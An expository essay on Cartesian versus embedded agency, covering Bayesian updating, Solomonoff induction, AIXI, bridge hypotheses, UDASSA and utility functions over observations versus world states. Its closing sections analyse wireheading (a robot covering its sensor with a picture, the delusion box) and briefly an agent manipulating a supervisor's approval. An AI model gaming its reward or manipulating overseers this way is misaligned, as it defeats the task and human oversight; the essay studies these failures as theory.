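# Cartesian and Embedded Agency: How a Bayesian Agent's Beliefs About Itself and Its Location Bear on Its Utility Function

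## What separates a Cartesian agent from an embedded one?

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. Theorists model a Cartesian (or dualistic) agent as separate from its environment. It receives information through one fixed channel and acts through another, and nothing else passes between it and the environment. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People and any machines we could build are embedded agents, but much of the mathematics of rational choice describes Cartesian ones.

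The difference matters for an agent that reasons with probabilities and has a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome would be. If the agent is part of the world, some of its beliefs about the world are about itself, such as where it is, what it will do, and whether it will still be running tomorrow. How much these beliefs change its choices depends on what its utility function scores. Given the same evidence, the agent may choose one action if the function scores its own observations, and another if the function scores the state of the world or what happens to "me".

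### How a Bayesian agent chooses

Suppose a robot's job is to keep a lamp lit. It has a light sensor, which reads "light" or "dark", and a button that toggles the lamp. Before checking the sensor, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the lamp is lit and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it is out. These probabilities are its prior.

The sensor is right nine times in ten, and it now reads "dark". Using Bayes's rule, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that reading under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "lit" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "out". Rescaling gives 0.31 for "lit" and 0.69 for "out". Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if the lamp is lit a moment later and 0 if it isn't. Pressing the button leaves the lamp lit only if it was out, so pressing has an expected utility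 of 0.69 and doing nothing has 0.31. The robot therefore presses the button. If the sensor had read "light", the same arithmetic would have given "lit" a probability of 0.97, and the robot would not have pressed it.

With more hypotheses the rule stays the same. If $w(\nu)$ is the agent's probability for hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the new evidence $e$, then

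$$w(\nu \mid e) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(e)}$$

The denominator is the overall probability the agent assigned to $e$, a weighted average of the probabilities its hypotheses assigned. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted $e$ better than this average and loses weight if it did worse. The agents in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, also learn this way. To choose, the agent averages the utility of each action over its updated hypotheses and takes the action with the highest average. It need not carry out these steps literally. The essay *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* explains that the definition concerns behaviour, and an agent may arrive at the same choices with much less computation.

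### Solomonoff induction and the universal prior

Someone gave the lamp robot its two hypotheses. An agent without that help needs many more, and in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to include every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence of symbols. The agent discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has observed and uses the rest together to predict what comes next. A program $\ell$ bits long gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves the weight, and ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. This weighting is called the universal prior, and prediction with it is called Solomonoff induction.

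*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out a guarantee that such a mixture offers, along with its drawbacks. If the process that generates the data is among the hypotheses, the mixture's predictions converge, with probability one, on the true probabilities. This condition is called realizability, and an embedded agent has trouble meeting it. A second guarantee holds for any data. If we measure a predictor's loss by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. A predictor with weight $2^{-100}$ can therefore beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, however long the data run on.

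The drawback is that no computer can carry out the procedure. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam. Suppose that some computable predictor converged on every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence by appending, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it.

Program lengths also depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes lengths by at most a constant, roughly the size of an interpreter, and defenders of the method often treat this as harmless. But Sterkenburg notes that for a given sequence, the choice of machine can make the difference as large as one likes. An argument that depends on a difference of a few bits should therefore specify the machine. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference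 for short programs explains the method's success, since the convergence proof requires only that every hypothesis get some positive weight.

### AIXI's decision rule

Solomonoff's method predicts but doesn't act. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds the acting. The agent and its environment take turns in numbered cycles. In each cycle the agent sends out an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward, which is a number. The actions and percepts so far are the agent's history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits AIXI's policy into one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight $W$ to each possible course of events:

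$$W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\, =\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last cycle is $m$, so $a_{1:m}$ is the whole list of actions and $e_{1:m}$ is the whole list of percepts. Each percept $e$ consists of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. $U$ is a universal Turing machine. Each $q$ is a program for $U$, has length $\ell(q)$, and represents one way the environment might work.

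The sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print those percepts when given those actions. This is Solomonoff's prior extended to programs that read actions, an extension that *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) also describes. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that fail to reproduce the percepts from earlier cycles.

The second step uses these weights to choose the action for the current cycle, $k$:

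$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \, \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \, \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) \; R_{k:m}$$

$R_{k:m}$ is the total reward still to come, from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$. The alternating $\sum$ and $\max$ operators represent planning, in the order the events would occur: each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each $\max$ picks the best action in response. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action with the highest score.

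For example, suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs are left. Under the first, which is 10 bits long, pressing a button earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, waiting earns 1 and pressing earns 0. Pressing scores $2^{-10}$ and waiting scores $2^{-12}$, a quarter as much, so AIXI presses the button.

No agent can earn more expected reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI is optimal in exactly this sense, and that another agent can still do better in a particular environment.

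The expression $U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}$ separates the agent from its environment. Every hypothesis AIXI can hold is a program $q$ that reads actions and outputs percepts. No such program produces the actions or contains the calculation that chooses them. The $\max$ operators, which are outside $q$, choose the actions. Because these operators continue to cycle $m$, the formula assumes that the same rule will still be choosing actions then, using an intact record of the past. A program can ignore the actions from some cycle on, as if the agent had been disconnected from its environment, but it can't represent a change in the rule that generates them.

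In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives two examples of events that such a model leaves out. One is eating a psychedelic mushroom, which alters one's thinking as well as one's sensations. The other is dropping an anvil on one's own head.

### The comparison with Descartes

The term "Cartesian" comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances that affect each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland*, he thought they interact in the pineal gland, a tiny organ in the centre of the brain that he regarded as the principal seat of the soul. AIXI's action and percept channels play a similar role, connecting the agent to its environment. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent*, describes the usual formal version as two separate Turing machines that read each other's output, and contrasts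 it with a human being, who is one collection of atoms among others.

Nobody has to believe in souls to build a Cartesian agent. An engineer may know perfectly well that the computer is a lump of matter and still give it hypotheses in which it isn't. (The authors behind *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) use "Cartesian agency" for language-model agents in which an engineered runtime turns the output of a learned core into actions.)

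*The Problem with AIXI*, an essay written as a dialogue, considers whether more data could cure the problem. A fictional defender of AIXI proposes a scanner that sweeps over the machine's own transistors and reports their states as observations, so that AIXI would learn how its hardware behaves. The reply is that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings very well but still plan as though its later actions came from undamaged memories. This is correct as a reading of the formula, because the scanner's reports only add further values of $o$ and leave the row of $\max$ signs unchanged.

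AIXI has another problem that is easily confused with this one. All its hypotheses are computable but AIXI itself is not, so, as Genewein and colleagues observe, it can't consider itself as part of its environment. A computable approximation might avoid this problem, but it would still be Cartesian if its hypotheses were programs that take actions as input and return percepts.

### Alexei and Emmy

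*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known account of what changes when the boundary between agent and environment is removed. It contrasts two characters, the first of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in any of them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the same comparison for AIXI, Hutter's own agent, and write that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

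Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed actions into, because the action she takes is itself a fact about the world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can study and improve herself, and other things can damage her. If the world is big enough, it may also contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which inputs and outputs are hers.

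Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems into four areas, while insisting that they are really one subject:

- Decision theory asks what it means to choose the best action when the agent's choice is itself part of the world it is reasoning about.
- Embedded world-models is the problem of reasoning well with models that must fit inside the world they describe, and that an observer builds from within it.
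- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can create or become a more intelligent successor that still pursues the original goals.
- Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of an agent, including any smaller optimisers it creates while searching for solutions, from working against the whole.

The survey's stated goal was to understand embedded agents like Emmy as well as Cartesian agents like Alexei were already understood. Some of the theory of embedded agents now exists. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines an embedded Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent's policy as well as its surroundings. The agent must therefore predict its own actions along with its percepts. The paper calls Cartesian agents "decoupled".

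### The lamp robot in a building of identical rooms

The lamp robot described so far is an Alexei, because there was only one lamp and we stipulated that the sensor and the button were connected to it. Suppose instead that the robot is in a building with several rooms that look exactly alike, each with a lamp, a button and a sensor. The robot may know the plan of the building and which lamps are lit. In some versions, the other rooms hold robots that run the same program and have had the same readings. A Cartesian model answers four questions about the robot by assumption, and all four are open in the building.

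In the first calculation, "the lamp is out" predicted a dark reading because "the lamp" could only mean the one in front of the sensor. "The lamp in room 2 is out" predicts nothing about the robot's next reading without the further claim that the robot's sensor is the one in room 2. Such a claim is a bridge hypothesis, which links the agent's percepts to particular parts of a modelled world. If every lamp in the building is out, the robot can't work out which room it is in from a dark reading, even if it knows everything else.

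What counts as the robot's action is also unclear. AIXI's action $a_k$ is a symbol it is free to set, but the robot's action is a motor pressing a button in one room, or perhaps several motors pressing several buttons if there are identical robots next door. According to Demski and Garrabrant, whether an agent in the two-robot case controls one body or both depends on how it draws the boundary around itself. They also describe a problem that arises even with a single robot. If the robot becomes certain that it will press the button, then "I don't press" has probability zero, and calculating the expected utility of not pressing by ordinary conditional probability means dividing zero by zero.

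AIXI by definition plans through cycle $m$, but an embedded agent may stop running before its plan ends. The robot's button might share a circuit with its power supply, so that pressing it lights the lamp but also switches the robot off. A plan that assumes the robot can press the button again tomorrow would then be mistaken. Whether the mistake matters depends on whether the robot wants the lamp to be lit or wants to see it lit.

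The last question is what the goal refers to. AIXI's goal is the sum of the rewards in its percepts, so it doesn't refer to any place or thing. "Keep the lamp lit" could mean that the sensor should read "light", that the lamp in room 2 should be lit, that the lamp in front of the robot should be lit, or that as many lamps as possible should be lit. With one room and a reliable sensor, all four goals lead to the same button presses. But suppose the building has three rooms, all dark, and the robot can press only one of two buttons. The first lights the lamp in its own room, and the second lights the lamps in the other two. A robot that wants as many lit lamps as possible presses the second button and doesn't need to know where it is. A robot that wants its own lamp lit presses the first. A robot that wants the lamp in room 2 lit can't decide until it has a probability for being in room 2.

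## How does a hypothesis say where the agent is?

To predict sensor readings, a plan of the lamp robot's building needs a bridge hypothesis that specifies which room the sensor is in and how its readings depend on a lamp's state. An example is "My sensor is in room 2, and it is right nine times in ten." If the plan shows that the lamp in room 2 is out, the plan and this hypothesis together give "dark" a probability of 0.9.

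### Cai and the coloured tiles

The robot's designers could tell it how its sensor works. Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* gives an example in which the agent must work this out for itself. An agent called Cai sees colours in groups of four. So far it has seen cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta (CYYM), followed by CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it wants to predict the next group.

Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid, in which every tile is black, white or grey. It takes the four colours in each group to come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Two hypotheses then fit everything it has seen:

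| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. |
| Physics | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Nothing else changes. |
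| Grey tiles now | One, in the upper right corner | Two, in both upper corners |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge and complicated physics, and hypothesis B has the reverse. (In both, a grey tile with two white neighbours can turn both of them grey as it turns white.) The next group of colours will distinguish them. Until it arrives, Cai's preference between them depends entirely on its prior, and therefore on how the prior penalises complexity in the bridge and in the physics.

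According to Bensinger, if complicated bridges are not penalised, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some elaborate experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, he says, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* he worries that any fixed line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses might lead us to penalise one kind too heavily.

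The choice can matter to Cai's goals even before the next colours arrive. Cai may want as few grey tiles as possible, and there is one under hypothesis A but two under hypothesis B, even though Cai's experiences so far are the same under both.

### What a location costs

One way to avoid a lopsided penalty is to measure both parts in bits and add them up. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, does this with a pair of programs. The first, $q$, prints the whole history of a universe as a string $u$. The second, $s$, reads $u$ and prints the observations $o$ of one observer in it:

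$$U(q) = u, \qquad U(s, u) = o$$

Hutter selects the pair with the smallest total length, $\ell(q) + \ell(s)$, among those that reproduce everything the observer has seen. The length of $s$ is the number of bits needed to pick out the observer's data stream within the described world. These bits specify both the observer's position and how its senses work. A Bayesian agent would instead keep all the matching pairs and weight each by $2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(s)}$.

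To show why $s$ has to count, Hutter joins the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on into one string. A very short program prints this string, and every finite pattern occurs somewhere in it, including a complete recording of our universe. If only $q$ counted, the string would be an excellent theory of everything. But it predicts nothing until we say where in the string we are, which takes about as many bits as the recording.

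Specifying a location inside an ordinary universe takes far fewer bits. By Hutter's rough count there have been about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a straightforward program for known physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits. A theory can therefore place us in an unremarkable part of a huge universe with few extra bits, and it can make up for them if the size of the universe makes its laws even slightly simpler.

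A hypothesis with a shorter $q$ can also need a longer $s$. A Sun-centred model of the planets has simpler motions than an Earth-centred one, but its $s$ must convert those motions into positions in our sky. If both models fit the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one gets more probability only if it saves more bits in $q$ than it adds in $s$.

Suppose, then, that two worlds fit an agent's percepts equally well. One takes 100 bits to describe, and the agent's location in it takes 40. The other takes 130 bits, but the agent is somewhere easy to specify, such as beside the only lamp, and its location takes 5. The totals are 140 and 135, so the odds are

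$$\frac{2^{-135}}{2^{-140}} = 2^5 = 32$$

to 1 in favour of the 130-bit world. Without the locating costs, the 100-bit world would have been ahead by $2^{30}$, or about a billion, to 1.

This calculation assumes that each world has only one location that would produce the agent's percepts. If the 100-bit world had 32 such locations, each with a 40-bit description, their weights would add up to $2^{-135}$ and the odds would be even. Changing the universal Turing machine could also reverse a difference as small as five bits.

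### The naturalized induction problem

To use Hutter's pairs, we must already know what counts as a universe and what counts as reading an observer's data from it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that both are unsettled. He uses "naturalized induction" to name the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner and carries out its computations. Solomonoff's problem is precise because it specifies which environments the learner might face, how to score its predictions, and how much weight each environment gets. Soares considers all three open questions for an embedded learner.

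Solomonoff's set of environments consists of all the computable ones. But most programs don't contain any given agent, so it would be strange to judge the agent by how well it would do in them. Keeping only the programs that contain it would require a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm, and nobody has one. The restricted set must also include the real world, whose physics may turn out to be unlike anything we expect.

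Solomonoff's score is the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to each bit that arrived, but an embedded learner can affect which bits arrive. For example, a robot that tapes over its light sensor will predict "dark" almost perfectly. It isn't obvious whether this should count as success, or how much credit a robot deserves for building a better sensor.

Solomonoff induction gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Soares wants a similar preference for simplicity among "possible realities", but that preference is hard to define before deciding what a possible reality is.

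Soares also has an example in which the agent's thinking has physical effects. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If two agents both send the action "crack the box", one that found a quick method gets ten prizes and one that overheated gets none. AIXI's hypotheses receive only the action, so they can't represent this difference. The agent needs a bridge from its own calculations to the hardware that performs them, as well as one from the world to its senses.

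### Does Solomonoff induction already learn bridges?

A defender of AIXI can reply that Solomonoff induction already includes every bridge we could write down. We can join Hutter's $q$ and $s$, with a few additional bits, into a single program that prints the agent's percepts, and this program is one of Solomonoff's hypotheses. If modelling the robot's sensor as a physical object improves predictions, programs that do so will gain weight. A reader commenting on *The Problem with AIXI* similarly argued that if naturalized induction is a computer program, AIXI's hypotheses include it by definition. The reader also suspected that bridge hypotheses only push the problem back a step.

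AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and it always identifies its percepts with a program's output. Bensinger calls this a "bridge axiom" in *The Problem with AIXI*, because AIXI can't assign it a probability or revise it. Even if a program simulates the robot's circuits down to the last atom, AIXI can't consider whether some of those circuits are AIXI.

Bensinger adds that programs gain weight only by predicting percepts that have already arrived. A program with an accurate model of the agent's hardware gains no weight from it until the hardware changes noticeably. He says there will always be simpler programs that have predicted just as well so far but go on to make unrealistic predictions. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a program that follows the laws of physics up to a certain moment and then departs from them needs extra bits to specify that moment.

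His argument is more convincing for the locating part. Suppose that the robot's program runs on chip 3, and engineers are about to move it to chip 7. One version of $s$ reads the memory cells on chip 3, and another follows the robot's program wherever it runs. Both use the same physics and match every percept so far, but they predict different percepts after the move. The robot's data fit both equally well, so the shorter one gets more weight, even if it isn't the one that tracks the robot.

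In cases like this, people can also learn from what happens to others. Bensinger points out that he can learn what a drug or a brain injury would do to him by seeing what it does to other people, because he thinks of himself as one of them. AIXI could predict how other robots behave after their chips are changed, but it has no hypothesis in which it is a robot of the same kind.

Bensinger argues in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that an agent would need bridges even if it understood its own hardware completely and saw its percepts as just another part of the physical world. Percepts change the agent's beliefs, and the agent must be able to compare the two even if both are patterns in the same circuits. Without a bridge, Cai would keep collecting colours without learning anything from them. The one possible exception he mentions is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses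 a whole policy in advance and doesn't update its beliefs, but he says he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

### UDASSA

So far the weights have applied to hypotheses about a stream of percepts. UDASSA applies them to single moments of experience, which its supporters call observer-moments. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". Under this assumption, you should reason as though your present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments. Finney (2005) proposed the combination on a mailing list in *UD + ASSA*, and *Summary of UDASSA* credits Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark with some of the ideas behind it.

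If a string $x$ describes an observer-moment completely, its weight is the probability that a universal Turing machine would print $x$ when given a random program:

$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Finney suspected that for observers like us, most of this sum comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out the observer. If so, $m(x)$ is approximately the sum of $2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(s)}$ over all pairs $(q, s)$ that produce $x$.

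Duplicates then add weight, so if a universe contains two exact copies of you that each take 40 bits to locate, together they contribute twice as much as one would. But copies with identical experiences can count unequally. One that takes 37 bits to locate contributes eight times as much as one that takes 40. Unequal weights also let UDASSA handle a universe with infinitely many copies, which can't all have the same positive probability. Most of them take so many bits to locate that the total stays finite.

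Counting copies is harder when a computer runs the mind. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* considers slicing a two-atom-thick computer that is running a simulated person into two computers, each one atom thick. There are then two simulations, but each takes more bits to specify, so their total weight can stay the same. For example, suppose we could locate the thick computer by specifying either of its layers, at 41 bits each. Its weight would be $2 \times 2^{-41} = 2^{-40}$, the same as the combined weight of the two thin computers after slicing. This implies that a simulated person on a thick computer counts for more than the same person on a thin one.

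A more serious objection is that $m(x)$, like Solomonoff's predictions, depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. *Summary of UDASSA* gives the usual defence, that changing the machine changes $m(x)$ by at most a constant factor. This works reasonably well for predicting a long stream of data, because the constant stays the same while evidence accumulates. It works less well for comparing two observer-moments, where there may be no further evidence to outweigh the constant. If translating programs between two machines takes 100 bits, the weights they assign to your present moment could differ by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. We could even design a machine that prints your present experience when given a one-bit program.

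UDASSA also doesn't specify how observer-moments connect over time, a gap that *Summary of UDASSA* acknowledges. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow, resulting in three people who are equally easy to locate. If you ask today how likely you are to end up as the original, counting the three final moments suggests one third, while following each act of copying in turn suggests one half. UDASSA gives each final moment a weight but doesn't specify which of them comes after your present one.

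### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller treats the step from one moment to the next as the basic law. In *Law without law* (2017), he starts from an observer's states and tries to derive the appearance of a physical world from them. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), he defends a recent version of this view, called Algorithmic Idealism, against objections from the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external physical world.

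In the version they discuss, a "self state" is a finite string of bits, $x$, that contains everything about an observer at one moment, including memories the observer isn't conscious of. The next state adds a bit $b$, which is 0 or 1, with probability

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{P(xb)}{P(x)}$$

Here $P$ is Solomonoff's mixture, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two possible bits add up to one. Müller interprets these probabilities as objective chances, not as the observer's beliefs. The self state has no location; in his words, "You are an unembedded pattern."

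Müller brings a world back into the theory with a theorem. The theorem concerns a computable world and a rule, which Müller calls a pointer, that tracks one growing string of bits within it. Together they give a probability distribution $\mu$ over how that string grows. If the shortest program for $\mu$ is $K(\mu)$ bits long, then with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ the observer's chances converge on those given by $\mu$. Observers should therefore expect their experiences to look as if they lived in a simple, lawful world.

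A program for $\mu$ will usually still have to describe both the world and the pointer, so locating the agent still adds to the program's length. A realist takes the pointer to represent a fact about where you are, which you may not know. For Müller, it is part of a compact way of predicting your next state, and there is no further fact about where you are.

The difference matters for Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from random matter, with false memories, and usually fall apart at once. In a universe that lasts long enough, they could vastly outnumber ordinary observers with the same memories. If you gave equal probability to being each of these observers, you would conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But then the knowledge of physics that led you to this conclusion would be worthless. Müller thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these observers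 you are, just as it is a mistake to ask whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right. He thinks you can only ask what will happen next. On his view, an ordinary next moment is far more likely than a sudden dissolution, however many Boltzmann brains there are, because only the ordinary one follows from the patterns in your present state.

McQueen replies that a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of its surroundings that make its disintegration predictable. Similarly, in Müller's example of an insect at the edge of a table, the insect's nervous system may contain enough information to predict its fall even though the insect is unaware of the edge. Müller answers that nearly all Boltzmann brains are random fluctuations with almost no connection to their surroundings, so their states contain no such information. That is enough to show that the number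 of Boltzmann brains doesn't by itself make it likely that you are one.

McQueen also asks what the chances are chances of, and this objection is harder to answer. If a self moves from state to state, then when someone makes two copies of a person, the self must go to one and leave the other copy without a self. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them, and McQueen argues that this requires the space and time that Müller has removed. Müller responds that the theory needs no self, and that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. But he accepts that the comparison has limits, because physicists can test quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment in front of other people, and in general nobody can do this with the chances in his theory. McQueen and Müller agree that what these chances mean and how an agent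 should make predictions when it can't read all of its own state both need more work.

The probabilities in Müller's theory could be enough for a robot that cares only about its future sensor readings. A robot that wants the lamp in room 2 lit would also have to settle on a world and a pointer before choosing a button, because in his theory room 2 exists only as part of a world that summarises the robot's states.

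## What can a utility function be about?

A Cartesian world model lets us distinguish wanting the sensor to read "light" from wanting the lamp to be lit. It contains the environment's states and the agent's observations, internal states (such as memories and beliefs) and actions. At each step, the environment's state and the agent's action determine the environment's next state, or the probability of each possible next state. The new state produces an observation, which changes the agent's internal state, and that internal state determines the next action.

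A utility function can score any of these, or several together. The simplest versions for the lamp robot are:

| Utility about | Goal | One way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The sensor reads "light". | Cover the sensor with a picture of a lit lamp. |
| Environment states | The lamp is lit. | Keep the lamp working. |
| Internal states | The robot believes the lamp is lit. | Overwrite the memory that holds the belief. |
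| Actions | The robot presses the button once a minute. | Press it, whatever the lamp does. |

Rewards count as observations here. A utility function over histories scores observations and actions together. People's goals usually mix these types. For example, someone may care about a friend's health, their own happiness and never telling a lie.

A utility function can also score an agent's decision rule, which turns its internal states into actions. Suppose an agent wants a human supervisor to approve of each action. Its best action may be to persuade the supervisor that it is conscious and deserves approval. If it instead wants to have the decision rule that the supervisor would approve of most, it has less reason to manipulate the supervisor, because a rule that did so openly would score badly, but it might still choose a rule that only looks safe.

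An agent's behaviour is seldom enough to tell which type of goal it has. If Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, we can say that she cares about the real world, or that she cares only about her observations and hates the observation of stepping into the simulator. The second description fits just as well but needs a special exception for every such case.

The four types also depend on the Cartesian boundary. An embedded robot's memory is a set of chips in the building, so a goal about its internal states is a goal about a small part of the world.

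### Expected utility in three cases

AIXI scores rewards. With hypotheses weighted by $w(\nu)$ as before, let $\nu^\pi(h)$ be the probability of history $h$ if $\nu$ is true and the agent follows policy $\pi$. The expected utility of the policy is then

$$V_{\text{reward}}(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_t \sum_{h_t} \nu^\pi(h_t)\, \gamma_t r_t$$

Here $h_t$ is a history up to time $t$, $r_t$ is its latest reward, and the discount $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to a reward at that time.

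Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility $u(h)$ for the whole history. For histories of a fixed length, this gives

$$V_{\text{history}}(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_h \nu^\pi(h)\, u(h)$$

This form covers goals that depend on order or on the agent's own conduct, such as "never press the button twice in a row". Wyeth and Hutter also let $u$ score histories that end early, which matters for agents that can be destroyed. For infinite histories the sum becomes an integral, and $u$ must be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change its value only slightly. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the time when it first takes a certain action. The agent should take the action eventually,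 but waiting one more step always earns a larger reward.

If utility is about the world, each hypothesis must also describe what happens out of the agent's sight. Let $z$ be a full course of events in the world that $\nu$ describes:

$$V_{\text{world}}(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_h \nu^\pi(h) \sum_z P(z \mid h, \nu)\, u_\nu(z)$$

The subscript on $u_\nu$ is there because "the lamp is lit" may correspond to different things in different hypotheses.

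Suppose two hypotheses give every history the same probability, whatever the agent does. In the first two formulas we could merge them into one, adding their weights, without changing any choice, but in the third we can't, because they may differ about $z$. Evidence can't change their relative weights, since each update by Bayes's rule multiplies both by the same number.

For example, suppose one of the robot's two buttons lights a lamp in a sealed room that the robot can never see into, and the other does nothing. The hypothesis that the left button works is one bit shorter than the hypothesis that the right one does, so it gets twice the weight. A robot that wants this lamp lit will press the left button, which it gives a two-thirds chance of working. After a million presses, the odds will still be 2 to 1. With a different universal Turing machine, the other hypothesis might have been shorter,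 and the robot would have pressed the right button instead. A robot that cares only about its sensor readings has no reason to prefer either button.

The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that if reward depends on a state the agent can't observe, there is in general no way to learn to do well, even when every mistake can be undone.

### The picture over the sensor

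Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 or 0 in each cycle. Hypothesis D is that the reward is 1 when the lamp is lit, and hypothesis P is that it is 1 when the sensor reads "lit". If the robot tends the lamp, the lamp is lit 80% of the time, so the average reward is 0.8 under both hypotheses. If the robot instead covers the sensor with a picture of a lit lamp, the sensor reads "lit" but the untended lamp stays out, so the reward is 0 under D and 1 under P.

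Let $p$ be the probability of P. For a reward-maximising robot that chooses only once, covering the sensor has an expected value of $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$ and tending has an expected value of 0.8, so the robot covers the sensor if $p > 0.8$. A robot that values the lamp gets 0.8 from tending and 0 from covering under both hypotheses, so it never covers the sensor.

Unlike the two hypotheses about the sealed room, D and P disagree about a percept. The reward maximiser can cover the sensor once and see what it earns. If it has $n$ cycles left and can take the picture down again, a test costs 0.8 if D is true and gains 0.2 in each of the $n$ cycles if P is true. The test is therefore worthwhile when

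$$0.2\,n\,p > 0.8\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{4(1-p)}{p}$$

With one cycle left, this gives the same threshold of 0.8. But if the probability of P is only 0.1, the robot should run the test whenever it has more than 36 cycles left.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a general version of the picture, which they named the delusion box. Along with each ordinary action, the agent chooses a function $d$, and when the environment sends an observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$ instead. Theorists also call this kind of self-deception "wireheading", after 1950s experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

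*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument for an agent that maximises reward. Let $P_{DB}$ be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and let $\bar r < 1$ be the average reward it could earn without using one. The maximum reward is 1, so using the box is worth at least $P_{DB}$. Not using it is worth at most $\bar r P_{DB} + (1 - P_{DB})$, which assumes that a world without a box gives the maximum reward. The agent therefore prefers the box whenever $P_{DB} > 1/(2 - \bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83. By exploring, an agent in a world with a delusion box can bring $P_{DB}$ arbitrarily close to 1.

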